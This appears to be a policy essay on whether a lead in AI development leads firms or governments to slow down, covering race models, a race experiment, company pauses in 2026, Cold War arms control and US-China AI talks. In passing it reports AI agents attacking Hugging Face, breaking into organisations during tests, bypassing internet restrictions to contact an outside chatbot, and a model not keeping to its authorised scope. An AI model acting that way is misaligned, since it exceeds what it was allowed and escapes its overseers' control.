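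All the companies would have to slow down together. If one adopts the slower pace alone, the others slow only part of the way, and they hardly respond to a small change in its pace. A company a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 per cent chance of winning the prize, compared with a third if all three are level. If it spent its whole one-year lead on safety, its chance of winning would fall by 22 percentage points, and it would get much less safety than a common rule would provide.

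Safety rules that don't limit speed would reduce the risk less than rules that do. On 29 September 2026, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. Gan expects the companies to keep racing as fast as before, though audits could reduce the risk by making them work harder on safety. If every company raised the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent, even though the companies would race faster.

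### An experiment on falling behind

These models assume that people calculate their interests correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people actually behave. They recruited participants online and paired them, with each person playing a company in a technological race. Their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

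In each round, both players chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won a prize worth £2, but could also lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this loss grew with the share of Unsafe choices, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

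From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and about 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent. The results did not support either of Fernández Domingos and Han's predictions, that people would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60 and that their attitudes to risk would influence how often they chose Unsafe.

The opponent's last move mattered much more. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were roughly twice as high when the opponent had just chosen it. This fits Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's view that racing encourages a rival to race.

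The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. After both players had chosen Safe, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out each player's first move (p = 0.113). But after a player's own Unsafe choice, a bigger lead went with slightly more Unsafe choices. Players who chose Unsafe also tended to get ahead, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a lead from the way they gained it.

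Fernández Domingos and Han looked for the effects of position and the opponent's moves only after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment needs to confirm these effects. The game also differs from AI development because only a winner could suffer a setback. A player who was behind could therefore gamble with little to lose, and nobody's recklessness harmed anyone else. An AI disaster could harm everyone, which should make careful companies more willing to cooperate but also gives them less protection from careless ones.

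### What leading companies did with their time

OpenAI had one of the longest leads of the current boom after it released GPT-4 in March 2023. That year it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on aligning superintelligent AI. It disbanded the team in 2024 and, according to a report cited by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, never kept the promise. A lead evidently doesn't guarantee that a company will use it to improve safety.

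Anthropic has made having a lead an explicit condition for pausing AI development. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more dangerous, and in earlier versions it promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

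Competition is the obvious explanation for this change, which fits Armstrong and colleagues' formula, in which a smaller lead means less safety. The change makes the policy more realistic but much weaker. A company usually holds first place for only weeks, so the condition will rarely be met for long, and Anthropic itself decides whether its lead is significant.

That same February, Anthropic began holding back Mythos so that selected partners could repair their software first. By Amodei's account, this probably used up much of a lead of several months. It is the best example so far of a company giving up a commercial advantage for safety. Anthropic was responding to a specific danger, the model's skill at hacking, and its lead made waiting practical because no competitor was about to sell an equally capable model. However, a developer can still use a model it withholds from customers, and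 Anthropic kept developing new ones. The time went more into protecting other people's computers than into making AI itself safer.

The pauses of August 2026 followed accidents. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI then stopped for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. It said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

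Neither company needed a long lead to pause, and both were releasing new models again by early September. Outside pressure may have contributed to the pauses. Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, had begun investigating AI companies before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. But the accidents explain what the companies paused better than the investigation does, because the companies stopped the kinds of work that had gone wrong.

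OpenAI paused again in September, this time stopping most work in which its most capable models used tools. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributes the decision to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. But the Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed US government websites. Both accounts point to an accident as the cause, though probing government sites would also have brought political pressure.

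Later that month, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). A lead can't explain this decision. Anthropic had just released Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58 on an index compiled by the research company Artificial Analysis, while OpenAI's best released model had scored 53 earlier in the month, so OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to release a new model.

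Fudenberg and Koh's account fits this better than Armstrong and colleagues' does. A company will stop even without a lead if it thinks continuing is dangerous enough to itself. OpenAI could have faced lawsuits and lost customers if it had sold agents that ignored their instructions. But a company has less reason to stop for a danger that hasn't yet caused an accident, or one that would mostly harm other people.

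Anthropic's decision to delay its next training run, which Amodei said no incident had prompted, is the best evidence that a leading company will slow down without an immediate crisis. Anthropic had ranked first on Artificial Analysis's index at the end of September. But it had had several accidents that summer and was publicly asking its competitors to slow down, so rushing ahead would have looked insincere. A clearer test would be a company with a large lead and no recent accidents that still stopped for several months to work on alignment. No leading developer had publicly done that by the end of November 2026.

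## Whether a lead brings rivals to an agreement

A government that wants to stay ahead may hope its lead will help it reach an agreement with its rival. Those who favour this approach argue that the stronger side gets better terms, and that a rival that can't catch up has good reason to accept limits on a contest it is losing. Sceptics reply that no government willingly accepts limits that keep it in second place. They expect a rival to sign only when it has nearly caught up, or when the limits would still let it catch up.

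Both claims can be true. Suppose an agreement would preserve the present gap, which is worth 70 to the leader and 30 to the follower (the numbers are invented). If they race instead, the follower may catch up, which is worth 40 to the leader and 60 to the follower. Otherwise the follower falls too far behind to catch up, which is worth 100 to the leader and 0 to the follower. Racing also lowers each side's payoff by 10.

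| Chance that the follower catches up | Racing is worth, to the leader | Racing is worth, to the follower | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 78 | 2 | The leader refuses |
| 50% | 60 | 20 | Both sign |
| 80% | 42 | 38 | The follower refuses |

Better terms could make the agreement acceptable to both sides in the top and bottom rows, because ending the race saves 20 units that they can share. But no terms will work if the two sides disagree enough about the odds. A follower that puts its chances at 80 per cent wants at least 38 units, and a leader that puts the follower's chances at 20 per cent wants at least 78. Together they want at least 116, but only 100 are available. A lead therefore makes a rival more willing to sign only if the rival believes the lead will last, and it can make the leader less willing.

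### An offer made under a monopoly

The United States made its most ambitious offer when its lead was greatest. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity in the world, starting with uranium mines. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counter-proposal:

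| | Baruch Plan | Soviet counter-proposal |
|---|---|---|
| First step | The authority surveys the world's uranium and takes over dangerous plants | Every country bans atomic weapons |
| America's bombs | America keeps them until the controls are working | America destroys them within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Enforcement | Inspectors look for violations, and no country can veto punishment | Each country punishes violators under its own laws |

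Each plan required the other side to give up its advantage first. Baruch's would have required the Soviet Union to open its mines and factories to foreigners and stop its bomb programme while America still had bombs. Gromyko's would have required America to destroy its bombs without any way to check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

The commission approved Baruch's plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet consent. Days before the vote, Soviet scientists had started their first nuclear reactor. Stalin had no reason to accept permanent inferiority when he expected to have his own bomb within a few years.

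The terms may have made refusal more likely. Dean Acheson, who had led the committee that drafted an earlier version, thought Baruch's demand for guaranteed punishment for violations would wreck any chance of Soviet acceptance. But Stalin was already rushing to build a bomb and might have rejected any plan with inspectors. Even with a monopoly on the bomb, the United States didn't have enough leverage to get an agreement, and a more generous offer might have failed too.

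### Acheson's situations of strength

As secretary of state from 1949, Acheson concluded that the West had to build "situations of strength" before it could expect useful agreements with Moscow. He thought Soviet leaders would exploit any weakness but adjust to facts they couldn't change. NSC 68 set out the military programme for this policy.

It was hard to know when the West was strong enough for talks, and a government that expects to be stronger next year can always find a reason to put them off. In March 1952 Stalin proposed reuniting Germany as a neutral country. The Western governments insisted on free elections first and kept working to bring West Germany into their defences. Historians still disagree about whether Stalin was serious.

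The best evidence for Acheson's approach came after he left office. In May 1955, the month West Germany joined NATO, the Soviet Union agreed to withdraw its troops from Austria after ten years of occupation. But Stalin had died by then, and Moscow also gained from the agreement because Austria promised to stay neutral.

### SALT I and the case for parity

The sceptics' best case is the first Strategic Arms Limitation agreement, SALT I, because the Soviet Union had rejected a similar idea when it was behind. In January 1964, when the United States had several times as many long-range missiles as the Soviet Union, President Johnson proposed a freeze on the numbers and types of long-range nuclear missiles and bombers. The Soviet Union refused and then built missiles quickly. Talks began in November 1969, when it had about as many land-based long-range missiles as the United States.

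In May 1972, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed a treaty limiting each country's missile defences and a five-year agreement freezing the number of missile launchers. The freeze left the Soviet Union with about 1,600 launchers on land to America's 1,054, and allowed it up to 950 on submarines to America's 710. The United States had more bombers and more than twice as many warheads, since many of its missiles carried several each. Each government could therefore tell its critics that it was ahead on some measure.

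An American lead did help with the treaty on missile defences. Soviet leaders worried that the United States would build a much better system, and the Nixon administration used its own programme as a bargaining counter. The United States was willing to give up missile defences, but it chose to protect its lead in missiles with several warheads, and SALT I put no limit on them. The Soviet Union soon built its own, which ended the American advantage and made American land-based missiles more vulnerable.

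### The INF Treaty and the case for strength

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is the best case for building up first. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. NATO decided in 1979 to deploy 572 American missiles in reply, unless talks made them unnecessary. In 1981 President Reagan offered to cancel the deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped its own intermediate-range missiles. Soviet leaders refused, and their negotiators walked out in November 1983 when the first American missiles arrived in West Germany.

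They agreed to return in January 1985. The treaty that Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed almost three years later banned all land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 of them and the United States 846. Reagan got roughly what he had asked for in 1981, and the Soviet Union seems unlikely to have given up its missiles if NATO had deployed none.

The build-up can't be the whole explanation, because for over a year its only visible result was that the talks stopped. Gorbachev, who took power in March 1985, wanted to spend less on weapons and more on reform. NATO was also catching up in this class of missile rather than extending a lead. The treaty abolished the class, so it left neither country in second place.

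Reagan did hope for a lead in space-based missile defence, and this made agreement harder. At Reykjavik in October 1986, he and Gorbachev discussed abolishing all their nuclear weapons. The talks broke down because Gorbachev wanted to confine research on missile defence to the laboratory, and Reagan refused. The INF Treaty became possible after Gorbachev stopped making it conditional on limits to missile defence.

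### How much so few cases can prove

These cases involve the same two countries, and more than the balance of power changed from one case to the next. New leaders came to power, and by 1972 spy satellites had made it possible to count missiles, which nobody could have done in 1946. Another pair of rivals did reach an agreement while one was ahead. In 1922 Japan accepted a limit of three battleships for every five that the United States and Britain each had. American factories could easily have outbuilt Japan's, so the limit protected Japan from falling further behind, and the Americans also promised not to fortify their bases in the western Pacific. In 1934 Japan gave notice that it was leaving the treaty.

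The type of agreement seems to matter more than the size of the lead. In 1963, when the United States was far ahead, the Soviet Union agreed to a hotline between the two governments and to a ban on nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Neither agreement stopped it from catching up. These few cases tentatively suggest that a rival that is behind will accept measures against accidents long before it accepts limits on its strength.

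### What Washington and Beijing agreed in September

The American and Chinese agreements of 2026 fit that pattern. At a summit in Beijing in May, the two governments agreed to begin a new round of talks on AI safety. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials believe such talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That prospect could give Chinese officials a good reason to disclose little.

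When Xi visited Washington in late September, the two sides agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange by November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026)). Their published accounts were almost identical, except that the American one used Trump's term "super intelligence" where the Chinese one used "AI". Neither side accepted any limit on its development of AI. Before the summit, Trump had written that both he and China wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)).

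The channel could be useful even if the two governments don't trust each other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely trigger for a warning. Each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which were serious enough to pass on. Even then, speed will be a problem, because a government can't warn the other about something its own companies haven't noticed.

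Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most that the United States and China can agree on. He said at a panel reported by VOA that the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If so, China is like the follower in the bottom row of the first table, which refuses to freeze a gap it expects to close. Even if he is right, widening the US lead to make China give up hope may not bring an agreement. The Soviet Union did not give up hope in 1946 or 1964, when it was much further behind than China is now, and a wider lead would give Washington less reason to offer anything.

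China also suspects that talk of restraint is a trap. This is a separate obstacle to an agreement, because the suspicion would remain even if China expected to stay behind. Czin, who described that suspicion to AFP, added that Americans disagree about what to do about AI (TechCentral.ie), so China can't be sure that the next US government would keep a bargain. Both sides are suspicious. In September Chinese state-backed media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" meant to help the United States, while Trump called fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

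### What came of the November round

On 10 November, before leaving for the APEC summit in Shenzhen, Bessent told an American audience that the United States and China expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik).

When Trump and Xi met on 19 November, Xi asked for coordination to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump, who rejected global rules in his APEC speech, sounded more flexible about a deal between the two countries. Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026) reports that he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not rules that would "destroy trillions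 of dollars of value".

The main result was an understanding about military AI. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included this. The same week, however, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration that nobody can win a nuclear war (Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026)). In 2024 the White House had also published a narrower understanding between President Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

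On the day of the meeting, *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, in the Brazilian news magazine Veja, reported that the two sides had yet to settle the details of the incident channel. Bessent insisted that the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition" and that the United States had to stay ahead.

So far the side that is ahead has resisted limits at least as firmly as the side that is behind. This fits the prediction in the top row of the first table and counts against the view that a lead will produce an agreement. But Xi risks little by calling for coordination while Trump rejects global rules, and he hasn't said what limits China would accept on its own developers.

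### Export controls in the bargaining

Export controls give the United States something to trade, but it has mostly traded them for things unrelated to AI safety. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the restrictions on Nvidia's H20 processor a negotiating chip in July 2025, after the government decided to allow sales again. In the trade deal of November 2025, China agreed to lift its controls on rare earths, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025). In return, the United States delayed for a year a rule that would have extended its restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted Chinese companies (Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China*).

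Using the controls to obtain limits on AI would be harder. The United States would be offering chips that help China catch up, so it would give up part of its lead to get the agreement. The offer is also worth less if China doesn't want the chips. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*, Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200s they were allowed to buy.

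New controls can also harm the talks. The Commerce Department restricted the renting of chips abroad on 16 November, three days before the presidents met. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. One strong option was to let China's ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States resume, since the suspension of that ban was due to expire later that month. The wider trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

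Yet Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, breaking nearly fifty years of precedent. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told Bloomberg that China needed to stop the "spiral of additional export controls" and that Trump was Xi's best hope of doing so (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). Pressure can evidently make a rival more willing to talk. But the talks produced no limits on AI, and tightening controls just before a summit makes it easier for Chinese officials to believe that restraint is a trap.

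### What verification could change

Each side would have less to fear from cheating if it could check on the other. The Baruch Plan required inspectors that the Soviet Union would not admit. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missile silos from space. By 1987, Gorbachev was willing to let Americans inspect Soviet missile sites.

A lead helps here because it gives a country a margin for error, which lets it accept weaker inspections than its rival can. Suppose a cheat could gain four months of progress before inspectors caught it. A country that started six months ahead would still be two months ahead, but one that started level would be four months behind. China has no such margin, so it would need better inspections of American companies than the United States would need of Chinese ones. It might also be less willing to let inspectors see its weaknesses.

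Amodei draws a similar conclusion about what to attempt first. He thinks an agreement with an authoritarian government needs either strong verification or a subject narrow enough that cheating would not give the cheat an overwhelming military advantage. Kumari (2026), in *US-China AI rivalry puts global AI governance at a crossroads*, sets out his possible agreements from the easiest to the hardest:

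1. A ban on certain dangerous uses of AI.
2. Tests of new models for the most serious risks.
3. A global body that sets standards.
4. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.
5. A limit on the overall pace of AI development.

Inspectors who counted chips would help most with the last two, since a country needs many chips to move fast. They could do little to check the promise that Trump and Xi made about military decisions. An officer who approves every target a computer suggests is only formally involved in the decision, and no inspector could tell from outside how carefully the officer had thought. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make. He added that the Chinese military wants AI in order to decide faster than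 its enemies.

Verification doesn't help with unequal terms. If inspectors could prove that both countries were keeping to a limit that kept China permanently six months behind, China would know exactly what it was giving up.

### When the leading firm proposes the limits

Companies face a similar choice when a front-runner proposes common limits, as Anthropic did in September. Its competitors had to decide whether Amodei wanted to make the industry safer or protect Anthropic's position, much as Chinese officials wonder about the United States. Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run two of them, have also called for stricter regulation, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. But a company can support regulation in general and still oppose any rule that would restrict it.

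A firm that is behind has less to lose from a temporary freeze. The leading firm has typically been overtaken after about seven weeks, so a company in second place can expect another chance soon after the limit ends. A company short of chips or money may welcome a limit, as Japan welcomed naval limits in 1922, because it would otherwise fall further behind. But the same limit might put a start-up out of business if it must impress investors within a year.

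Anthropic also accepted some limits before anyone else did, by inviting in outside evaluators and adopting its own 14-day wait. These steps are better evidence of good faith than a proposal alone, and the United States has made no comparable gesture to China. If persuasion fails, Congress can impose the same rule on every American company, but no government has that power over both the United States and China.
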